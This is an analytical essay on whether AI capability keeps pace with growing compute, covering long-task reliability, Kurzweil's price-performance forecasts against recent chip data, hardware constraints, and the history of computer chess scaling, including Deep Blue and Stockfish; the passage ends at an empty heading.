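Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it. But he also claims that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

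Profits can grow despite diminishing returns in ability, as long as revenue rises by a larger factor than cost. Suppose each extra point of ability takes ten times the investment, and a model that cost $1 billion brings in $2 billion. If each point also multiplies revenue by 20, the next model costs $10 billion and brings in $40 billion. If revenue only quadruples, that model would bring in $8 billion and lose $2 billion.

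Ord writes that financial returns may scale much better than technical measures of quality, and that increasing returns would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. Returns are hard to judge partly because ability has no natural unit. In Thompson and colleagues' chess data, each tenfold increase in computing power goes with about 240 more Elo points. This looks like a steeply diminishing return in Elo points, but by the Elo formula it roughly quadruples the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

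Altman offers no data for his claim about value. If he is right that a given level of ability costs a tenth as much a year later, customers benefit, but the developer that reached it first has little time to earn back what it spent. AI could be worth far more to society than companies spend on it and still be a bad investment for them.

### Small gains in accuracy and longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues offer a reason a model's value might rise faster than its test scores. By their formula, a model has an even chance of completing a task of ln 0.5/ln p steps, where p is its accuracy per step. That is about 69 steps for a model with an accuracy of 0.99 and 693 for one with 0.999. On a test of single steps, the two models' scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

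Under the formula, doubling the length of the task requires roughly halving the error rate per step. If that error rate fell with compute as slowly as the loss does in Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the length would take about a million times the compute. The argument therefore depends on how fast extra compute reduces errors per step, which researchers have to measure.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the necessary knowledge and the plan, so they were testing only whether the model could carry out the plan. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, that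 means an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. But the team had at most four sizes from any one family of models, too few to fit a scaling law.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they made more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in it. Increasing model size did not prevent this. The formula's assumption of independent errors therefore fails for these models, because one mistake makes the next more likely. However, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

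Another test measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly managed at most six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

These results are good evidence that very small error rates make much longer tasks possible. They are weaker evidence for brute-force scaling, because the biggest improvement came from models that were trained differently and used more computing per answer. That computing may be manageable, since a model that writes out every step produces text roughly in proportion to the length of the task. But the task is unusually simple. The model never has to decide what to do next, and a short conventional program could do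 the sums perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Similar mathematics suggests that high reliability is also hard to achieve. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord suggests that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one. A user who needed 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take a person no more than about 52 seconds.

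More recent work casts doubt on whether scale will keep improving reliability over long outputs. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that when language models write long factual texts, larger models start with fewer errors but their accuracy declines faster as the text goes on. On one test, the share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 37% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 52% for one with 1.7 billion, while the measure of decline rose from 14% to 49%. The larger model was still more accurate overall, but its early accuracy would be a poor guide to its later accuracy.

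Reliability may also have a ceiling that no model can pass. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has such a ceiling because the available context doesn't fully determine the right output. More context can remove some of that uncertainty, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. If the ceiling on each step were 99.9%, a model that never corrected its mistakes would fail a 700-step task more than half the time, however much compute was used to train it.

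## Whether computing became cheaper at the rate Kurzweil projected

If each gain in ability takes far more computing than the last, progress depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil's 2001 curve gives a figure for every year, so anyone can check it against actual prices. For the end of 2025, it projects about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000, doubling about every 0.9 years.

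### The curve and the prices of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits, or binary digits, in each number it handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, so chips can process more of them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones. Both come to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations. To get 8-bit operations per $1,000, divide the figure for 2025 by eight and multiply by 1,000:

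1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 8 × 1,000 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

Kurzweil's curve is about 600 times higher. It passes 1.75 × 10¹⁴ in 2017, so by this measure computing was more than eight years behind his projection. The delay is also growing, because Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%) gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, about twice as long as the curve's.

Part of the gap comes from inflation. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so his $1,000 corresponds to about $1,900 at the end of 2025. Adjusting for inflation reduces the shortfall to about 330-fold. Using the best chip, Google's TPU v6e, instead of the average purchase reduces it further, to about 130-fold. That chip provides 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. However, Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made, and an outside buyer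 would probably have paid more.

Other corrections widen the gap. The 2025 figure uses peak speed, but AI training typically achieves between 20% and 70% of the peak. It also includes only the price of the chip and its card, while Kurzweil plotted whole calculators and computers. If a system runs at 40% of its peak speed and the rest of the machine costs as much as the chip, the inflation-adjusted shortfall for the average purchase rises to about 1,700-fold.

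Using 8-bit numbers is fairly generous to Kurzweil. The shortfall would double with 16-bit numbers and halve with 4-bit numbers. Low-precision AI chips are the closest match to the simple neural-network calculations he assumed from 2000 onwards. But chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and one of Kurzweil's calculations may need both.

Computing continued to get exponentially cheaper, but the improvement did not keep accelerating as Kurzweil had projected. Measured from the curve's value for 2000 and adjusted for inflation, price-performance rose about 130,000-fold by the end of 2025, doubling every year and a half. In 2001, Kurzweil had measured a doubling time of about a year and expected it to keep shrinking.

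### Why published doubling times differ

Other studies find even slower growth, mostly because they count different hardware. An earlier Epoch AI study examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs are chips originally built to draw images and now do most AI training. The study measured 32-bit performance and weighted rarely bought gaming cards the same as popular ones. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* covers an older period and also relies on release prices, which were often hard to find.

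Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied only the class of chip that most AI developers use. They collected data on 102 models released from 2007 to 2025 but had to exclude about a third from the price analysis.

| Source | Hardware | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Better-value chips, up to early 2017 | 3.7 years |
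| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | GPUs used for machine learning, up to 2023, 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Much of the remaining difference comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The first version, introduced in 2017, could do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Epoch AI's earlier work analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two because both compete for space on the same chip. They found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 30%. They did not adjust prices for inflation, so the real growth was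 slightly faster.

Some of this growth will be hard to repeat. Epoch AI found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit tensor cores made the same chip about 13 times as fast on average. At the usual pace of 32-bit progress, a gain that size would take more than eight years. But designers can halve the length of a number only a few times before it becomes too imprecise to be useful. Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain in AI speed between 2016 and 2024 has the same weakness. It compares 16-bit operations with 4-bit ones and assumes that the newer chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. Without the shorter numbers and the skipped calculations, the gain is about 130-fold.

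The estimate of 1.7 years covers only twelve quarters of very uneven growth. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so its price-performance is about 37 times as high, which also works out to 49% growth a year.

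Peak speed has improved much faster than the ability to move data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only 8% a year, a rate at which it takes about nine years to double. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for data have therefore gained less than the increase in peak speed would suggest.

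### Attempts to defend or extend the curve

Critics questioned the trend early on. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, by the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi (2002), argued that popular versions of Moore's law did not fit the semiconductor industry's record. The next year, *Technological Acceleration* (Emerson, 2003) announced a debate at Stanford between Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton. Kurzweil considered transistor counts too narrow a measure and preferred speed per unit of cost, which also reflects improvements in computer design. Prices since then support his claim of exponential growth, but his trend fit twentieth-century data better than it predicted later prices.

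The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil named several possible successors to chip shrinking but gave no reason why they should improve at the same pace. Kling compared this to assuming that an economic trend will continue after the structure of the economy changes. Kurzweil relied on the record of four earlier changes in computing technology, but the three-dimensional circuits he expected next have not replaced the integrated circuit. Progress has come mainly from specialising integrated circuits for AI, with lower precision, more parallel units and faster memory.

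The investor Steve Jurvetson extended Kurzweil's chart in *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024). The extended chart shows a 10²¹-fold improvement in computation per dollar, and Jurvetson recommends planning for the trend to continue for another twenty years. The improvement averages one doubling every 1.8 years over the 128 years, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured recently. The chart is decent evidence for steady exponential growth, but the recent rate is hardly faster than the average since the 1890s.

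Jurvetson's chart also makes the trend look somewhat stronger than it is. It shows only the machines at the frontier and leaves out thousands below it, including everything Intel had made in the previous fifteen years. Its newest points are chips designed for 8-bit AI calculations, which are easier than the calculations older machines performed. The last point is a forecast for 2026 that assumes the company Mythic makes its chip with a newer manufacturing process.

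Kurzweil has continued the chart himself, including in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. When presenting it, he gave about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for a Google computer and 500 billion for a newer Nvidia chip, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His 2001 formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for mid-2023 and 3.4 × 10¹⁶ a year later, so his recent figures fall short by a factor of roughly 70 to 120.

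One defender of the curve argued in 2023 that the slower estimates came from looking at short time frames. On this view, a study of recent GPUs covers only one of Kurzweil's paradigms and misses the jump to the next, and anyone who had extended a plain exponential trend at any time in the past century would have guessed too low. As evidence, the defender cited a $270 gaming card, the AMD RX 7600, claiming that it lay on the long-run trend. The card performs 21.4 trillion operations per second, so $1,000 buys about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, about a two-hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that date.

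Opponents replied that there was no good theoretical reason to fit a double exponential, and that transistors were getting close to the size of atoms. They also pointed to Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B300 uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation at peak speed, nearly a hundred million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, but chips are still far from the limit, so it does not explain the slower progress so far. Transistor size is a more immediate problem.

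Defenders of the curve also argued that prices can fall even if chips do not improve, because manufacturing becomes more efficient and sellers accept smaller profits. This is true, but sellers can give up their profits only once. If a chip sells for four times what it costs to make, selling it at cost would double performance per dollar twice. Prices since then provide a short test of the two forecasts. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance an average dollar bought rose 2.5-fold, while Kurzweil's formula predicted an eightfold rise.

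Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer a likely reason why growth did not accelerate. They calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Kurzweil's model assumes that the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to the resources devoted to computing. If research effort fairly represents those resources, an 18-fold increase should have made chips improve far faster. The industry instead needed the extra researchers just to keep the growth rate roughly constant. This is strong evidence against the model's assumption of proportionality, which produces its double-exponential growth.

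### How much the shortfall changes the dates

A longer doubling time makes Kurzweil's dates more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, matching the brain takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 3 years on Kurzweil's curve and about 5.6 years at Epoch AI's rate.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways to estimate the computing power needed. These included counting the brain's connections, comparing small parts of it with programs that do similar work, and calculating limits from its energy use. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Most of his preferred estimates lay between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so Kurzweil's 2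 × 10¹⁶ is towards the upper end. The table shows when $1,000 buys each level of computing power on Kurzweil's curve, and when it would do so if price-performance kept growing by 49% a year from its end-of-2025 level.

| Operations per second | Kurzweil's curve | Growth of 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 | Before 2023 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2019 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's estimate for one brain) | 2023 | 2037 |
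| 10¹⁷ | 2025 | 2041 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ (his estimate for all human brains) | 2049 | About 2095 |

For a single brain, the slower growth delays Kurzweil's date by about 14 years. The range of Carlsmith's estimates makes a larger difference, because it spans a factor of 10,000, or more than 22 years at the current rate. Anyone who accepts 10¹³ can say that cheap hardware passed the brain long ago, while someone who accepts a high enough estimate can still argue that it is decades away.

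The delay is much more damaging to Kurzweil's later dates. His forecast that $1,000 of computing would match all human brains by 2049 depends on growth getting faster for another two decades. At a steady 49% a year, it would come true almost half a century late. His 2045 date for the Singularity has the same problem, because he expected enormous amounts of cheap computing by then.

These dates are also for a $1,000 machine, and AI developers can spend far more. At average prices in late 2025, $1 million bought chips with a combined peak speed of about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. Slow progress in price-performance therefore delays cheap machines more than it delays the first expensive ones.

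### Why training compute grew so much faster

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year. If leading developers' chips improved at that average rate, spending on each training run had to rise about 3.4-fold a year (1.49 × 3.4 ≈ 5). On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute and higher spending for the rest. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2023, writing that better hardware had played only a modest role in the increase.

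Training compute can grow through faster chips, more chips or longer runs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 62% a year, partly because newer models were more expensive. At that rate, fivefold annual growth requires about three times as many chips each year if training runs stay the same length, or about 2.6 times as many if each year's runs are 20% longer than the previous year's.

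Developers cannot keep lengthening runs at that rate for long. If run length grew by 20% a year, it would rise from 100 days to about eight months in five years. By the time such a run finished, its chips and methods could be out of date.

Sales of AI chips show a similar pattern across the industry. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in spending on these chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Spending rose fivefold in two years. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Higher spending and cheaper computing together increased the computing power sold each year almost twelvefold. Cheaper computing accounted for about a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The totals include chips for running models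 as well as training them, so they do not measure the size of any single training run.

In Kurzweil's model, growing spending makes price-performance improve faster. But spending has affected AI mainly by letting companies buy many more chips. That helps explain how AI could advance quickly even though his price forecast failed. It also means that the advance depends more on budgets than his argument suggested.

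### Money, power and chips

Spending on AI chips tripled in 2024 but rose by only about 63% in 2025. If spending kept growing by 63% a year and performance per dollar by 49%, the computing power sold would rise about 2.4-fold a year, far below fivefold. A single developer could exceed that rate for a while by devoting a larger share of its chips to one training run.

Electricity is another constraint, because chips have become faster partly by using more power. Nvidia's top data-centre GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* estimates that computers' performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but only about every 2.5 years by 2015. Specialised AI chips have improved faster than that. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per watt, measured on each year's best Nvidia GPU, rose by 55% a year,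 doubling about every 1.6 years.

Even at that rate, fivefold growth in training compute requires about 3.2 times as much power each year if runs do not get longer. A developer whose training run used 100 megawatts would need 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, for a run two years later and 10 gigawatts for one four years later. Developers can spread a run across several sites, but they still need power stations and grid connections, which often take years to build.

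The supply of advanced chips depends on a few difficult manufacturing processes. Nvidia's largest GPUs are close to the maximum size that chip-making equipment can print in one piece. Larger chips are also more likely to contain defects, so Nvidia adds spare circuits and now joins two pieces of silicon into one GPU. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, whose high price limits how quickly memory per dollar improves.

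US export controls restrict supply further. Under the 2025 rules, the best Nvidia GPU available in the United States had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one Nvidia could sell to restricted countries. A December 2025 agreement to allow exports of the H200 could reduce that gap to about 3.5 times. Domestic production in China cannot yet make up the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies such as Huawei had production capacity equal to about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to about 2% in 2027.

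## What faster hardware bought in computer chess

Chess has records of both how much computing programs did and what it achieved, whereas price records show only how many operations people could afford. Programs have played since the 1950s, the Elo scale measures their strength, and many of their builders reported how many positions the programs examined per second. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plots a rise from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold, or about 80 points per doubling. But Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, so not all of those points came from speed.

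### What one more ply costs

A chess program chooses its move by building a game tree. It tries every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each of those, then every answer to each reply. A move by one side is called a ply. At some depth the program stops and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then works back to the current position, taking the highest score among the continuations where it is the program's turn to move and the lowest where it is the opponent's.

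The branching factor is the number of legal moves from each position. It is about 35 in a typical middlegame, so a full search reaches about 1.5 million positions at four ply and 53 million at five.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with much less work. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it at least level, whatever the opponent does. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. It can drop B without examining the other replies, since B is already worse than A. If the program always examined the best moves first, a four-ply search would need only 2 × 35² − 1, or 2,449, positions at the final level instead of 1.5 million. Each further ply would multiply the work by about the square root of 35, or 5.9, on average.

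If b is this effective branching factor and N is the number of positions a program can examine, the depth it reaches is about

d = ln N / ln b

Each extra ply therefore takes b times as much computing, so a machine twice as fast searches only ln 2/ln b of a ply deeper. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata put b at four or five for Deep Blue. Doubling its speed would then add about half a ply. If every extra ply adds the same number of rating points, strength grows with the logarithm of speed.

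Deep Blue's record is roughly consistent with this. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), by the machine's builders, reports an average of 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the 1997 match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. In that time the machine searched all lines to an average depth of 12.2 ply, and it typically gave up another two ply to follow forcing sequences further. If it could otherwise have reached 14.2 ply by searching 23 billion positions, each ply multiplied the work by about 5.4.

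### Kurzweil's forecast and the machines

In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil observed that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans hardly improved. He extrapolated this trend and expected a computer to beat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

The forecast was more accurate than the judgment of some strong players. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, who won a match against a Deep Blue prototype in 1993, called it nonsense to think a machine could beat Kasparov in 1994 and suggested it might take twenty years. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) quotes him in its history of these contests.

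Kurzweil's rate is close to the 46 points a year implied by Moravec's end points. Müller and Schaeffer's chapter headings suggest slower progress, with ratings of 1600 for the machines of 1957 to 1969 and 2750 for those of 1996 and 1997. That is about 34 points a year between the midpoints of the two periods. At that rate, programs would have needed nearly eleven years to close the gap that Kurzweil expected them to close in eight. His forecast was good, but less precise than its one-year miss suggests.

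Most of the machines that closed the gap came from Carnegie Mellon University or from researchers who had moved from there to IBM. The ratings in this table are Müller and Schaeffer's round figures for each period.

| Machine | Positions per second | Rating for the period |
|---|---|---|
| HiTech, late 1980s | About 175,000 | 2500 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | About 700,000 | 2500 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50 to 100 million | 2750 |
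| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average | 2750 |

HiTech scored four wins and two draws at a tournament in The Hague in 1990, and its wins included one against David Bronstein, a former world title challenger. Deep Thought was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Between Deep Thought and the 1997 Deep Blue, speed doubled about seven and a half times and the rating rose by 250 points, or about 33 per doubling. That is less than half the gain per doubling that Moravec's end points imply, though the ratings are too rough to support a firm conclusion.

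Kurzweil put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions per second, a figure many other accounts repeat. Campbell and colleagues report speeds close to that in quiet positions, but only about 100 million in tactical ones. Kurzweil's figure is nearly 60% above the average in the match. His estimate that specialised chess chips ran about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors is more accurate. Each of Deep Blue's 480 chips examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, while a leading program for personal computers managed 15,000 to 20,000, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in *BYTE* magazine.

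### Deep Blue and the claim that quantity became quality

Kasparov won the 1996 match 4 to 2 but lost the opening game, in which Deep Blue offered a pawn. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for Time, he wrote that he thought this a very human move, because he could find no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back and he expected computers to value material above everything else. He wrote that he could feel "a new kind of intelligence across the table". A column in Time reported him as saying that with Deep Blue, quantity had become quality.

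A deep search can produce a pawn sacrifice without any concept of a sacrifice. If the opponent has to give the pawn back within the program's search depth, the program counts equal material at the end of the line and chooses the move for its other advantages. A human who cannot calculate that far would need intuition to play it, so the move can look like a new kind of thinking even if the program chose it the same way it chooses every other move. In his essay, Kasparov described the intelligence he had seen as "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind", which he thought gave him a few more years.

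Kasparov lost the rematch by 3½ to 2½ fifteen months later. Deep Blue had more than twice as many chess chips by then, but it also had a redesigned evaluation function, which recognised over 8,000 features of a position instead of about 6,400. Some of the new features addressed faults exposed in the 1996 games. Campbell and colleagues had concluded the search was already good enough, and they spent most of the time between matches on the evaluation function.

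Simon and Munakata, who were outside the project, similarly attributed most of Deep Blue's improvement to chess knowledge, because a doubling of speed could add only a fraction of a ply. Grandmasters had noticed a qualitative change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of positions. The match scores are consistent with this conclusion. By the Elo formula, Deep Blue went from performing 120 points below Kasparov to about 58 above him. One doubling at the average rate Thompson and colleagues found for chess, about 72 points, would explain less than half of that change, but six games are far too few to measure the change accurately.

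Speed and knowledge were also hard to separate in Deep Blue, because its hardware let it use more chess knowledge with little loss of speed. On an ordinary computer, adding a feature to the evaluation function slows the search, and the program may end up playing worse. Deep Blue's chips computed the evaluation in circuitry, in a time that did not grow with each feature. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, wrote that speed was secondary in their design, though still important (Hsu, 1999, in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

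The match did not settle who was stronger. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, he would have won the match by the same margin. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, wrote in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that Kasparov was still much the better player and had lost his nerve.

### Twelve doublings with the same program

Chess machines have improved through both faster hardware and better programs. An experiment can separate the two effects by holding the program fixed. Hippke did this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, using Stockfish 8, a leading free program from 2016 with a hand-written evaluation function.

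He started from a published rating. On a 2.4 GHz processor from the mid-2000s, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That is 22.5 seconds per move, and at about 777,000 positions per second it gives roughly 17.5 million positions per move. He then played the program against a copy with half as much time and converted the score into a rating difference. Next, that slower copy played one with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings. Read from the slow end upwards, the results are:

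| Positions per move | Rating | Gain from four doublings | Average per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 97 | 24 |

Faster hardware alone took the program from the level of a good club player to well above any human. But the gain in playing strength from each doubling of computing power shrank, whereas a logarithmic relation would have kept it constant. The last sixteenfold increase in computing power added about a ninth as much strength as the first.

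The measurements near the top are imprecise because Hippke played only 100 games per match there, compared with 1,000 in the lower half. If 70% of the games were draws, a 100-game match would measure the rating difference to within about 37 points. The true gain from the final doubling, which he measured at 14 points, could then be anywhere from zero to about 50. Together, the last four doublings would add 97 points, give or take 75. Even 172 points is less than a fifth of 899, so the decline is real for this program and this kind of match.

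Draws may explain much of this flattening. Suppose two programs play so accurately that 90% of their games are drawn, and the faster one wins all the rest. It scores 55%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of only 35 points. As play approaches perfection, a faster program has fewer mistakes to punish, so rating gaps shrink however much deeper it searches. If so, the flattening is partly a property of chess and its rating scale, and we shouldn't assume the same curve for a task without such a ceiling.

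Self-play adds another uncertainty because both copies misjudge the same kinds of positions, so extra depth may help more or less than it would against a different program. The twelve differences also form a chain, so an error in one match shifts every rating below it.

Gains shrink at different points for other programs. In data Hippke added for Houdini 3, a program from around 2013, gains fall below 70 points per doubling only beyond 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. One commenter asked whether Stockfish was simply better optimised for small amounts of hardware. Hippke replied that developers test most changes in very fast games because they cannot play thousands of long ones after every edit.

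People had predicted a levelling-off many times before it appeared. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team recalled in 2005 that sceptics expected progress to tail off at a rating of around 2200, then 2400, then 2500, and redrew the graph each time programs passed the mark. He thought yearly progress was slowing by then but saw no reason for it to stop soon. Both observations fit Hippke's curve, which flattens well above where people first expected.

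### What better programs contributed

In October 2002, Kramnik drew a match with Deep Fritz, a commercial program that ran without special chess chips. In an essay on the match that year, Kurzweil argued that the result was a step forward from Deep Blue's victory five years earlier. Deep Fritz had about 1.3% of Deep Blue's speed, and he attributed its comparable strength to better pattern recognition in deciding which lines of play to stop searching. He expected programs on ordinary personal computers to beat all humans routinely later in the decade.

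Using Deep Blue's measured average speed instead of 200 million positions per second raises Deep Fritz's relative speed from 1.3% to about 2%. That is a gap of between five and six doublings. At 72 rating points per doubling, Deep Fritz's better software would have had to make up about 400 points for the two machines to be equally strong. This estimate is rough, because the machines never played each other and each faced a different champion in a short match.

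Kramnik made a more direct comparison while preparing to play Deep Fritz. He ran Fritz on his laptop through the games of the 1997 match. When a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same one as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. When it depended on positional judgment, Fritz's choice was usually slightly better. This is one expert's opinion of six games, but both machines faced the same positions, so it is better evidence for Kurzweil's view than the two match results.

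Kramnik lost his second match against Deep Fritz in 2006, and he judged that by about 2010 humans had no chance left. Kurzweil's second chess forecast was about right too. In 1999 Hsu wrote that a newer manufacturing process and a new design could raise the speed of one chess chip to about 30 million positions per second, which might be enough for a laptop to beat the champion. Better programs on general-purpose processors made special chips unnecessary.

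*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tried to measure the software's share directly by estimating how Stockfish 8 would have played on old computers. Hippke estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level, about 2850 Elo, on a 486 processor from 1994. He put the advantage of modern programs at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or roughly ten years of hardware progress. When he repeated the estimate with directly measured search speeds, the date moved to 1997. The PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006.

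The exact years are uncertain because Hippke's matching of speeds to dates could be off by "a factor of a few." In his table, Stockfish 8 passes a rating of 2850 with between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion per move. Even if ratings from computer lists and human tournaments are not quite comparable, and a position takes more work in one program than in the other, Stockfish needed far less search for similar strength.

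Software also kept improving after extra speed had stopped helping much. Hippke reports that Stockfish 11 was about 150 rating points stronger than Stockfish 8 at the same speed. At the top of the range he tested, sixteen times the computing power made Stockfish 8 only 97 points stronger.

Programmers used cheap computing as well as ideas to find these gains. Testing a small change by playing thousands of fast games is practical only on fast machines. Stockfish 8 might have run well on a 486, but its developers could hardly have tuned it on one. Comparing old and new programs on the same hardware counts gains found through such testing entirely as software progress.

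Programs that relied on human knowledge and little computing did not do well either. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, said in 1994 that his team's program would examine only 20 or 30 positions, as a master does, while Deep Thought examined 150 million in three minutes. The machines that later beat the champions followed Deep Thought's approach.

### From hand-written to learned evaluation

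DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, changed the method more deeply. It started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. A neural network replaced the hand-written evaluation function and estimated who was likely to win and which moves were worth examining. Leela Chess Zero follows the same approach, and Stockfish added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020.

These programs still search a tree, but they judge positions with a trained network. This required more computing power, because training such a network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. Faster hardware alone was not enough, because it would never have turned Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function into a learned one.

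The learned method is not better at every scale. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of about 3000 on old hardware, and that some networks might not run on such machines. Whether a new mechanism helps can therefore depend on how much computing power is available.

### What kind of gain this was

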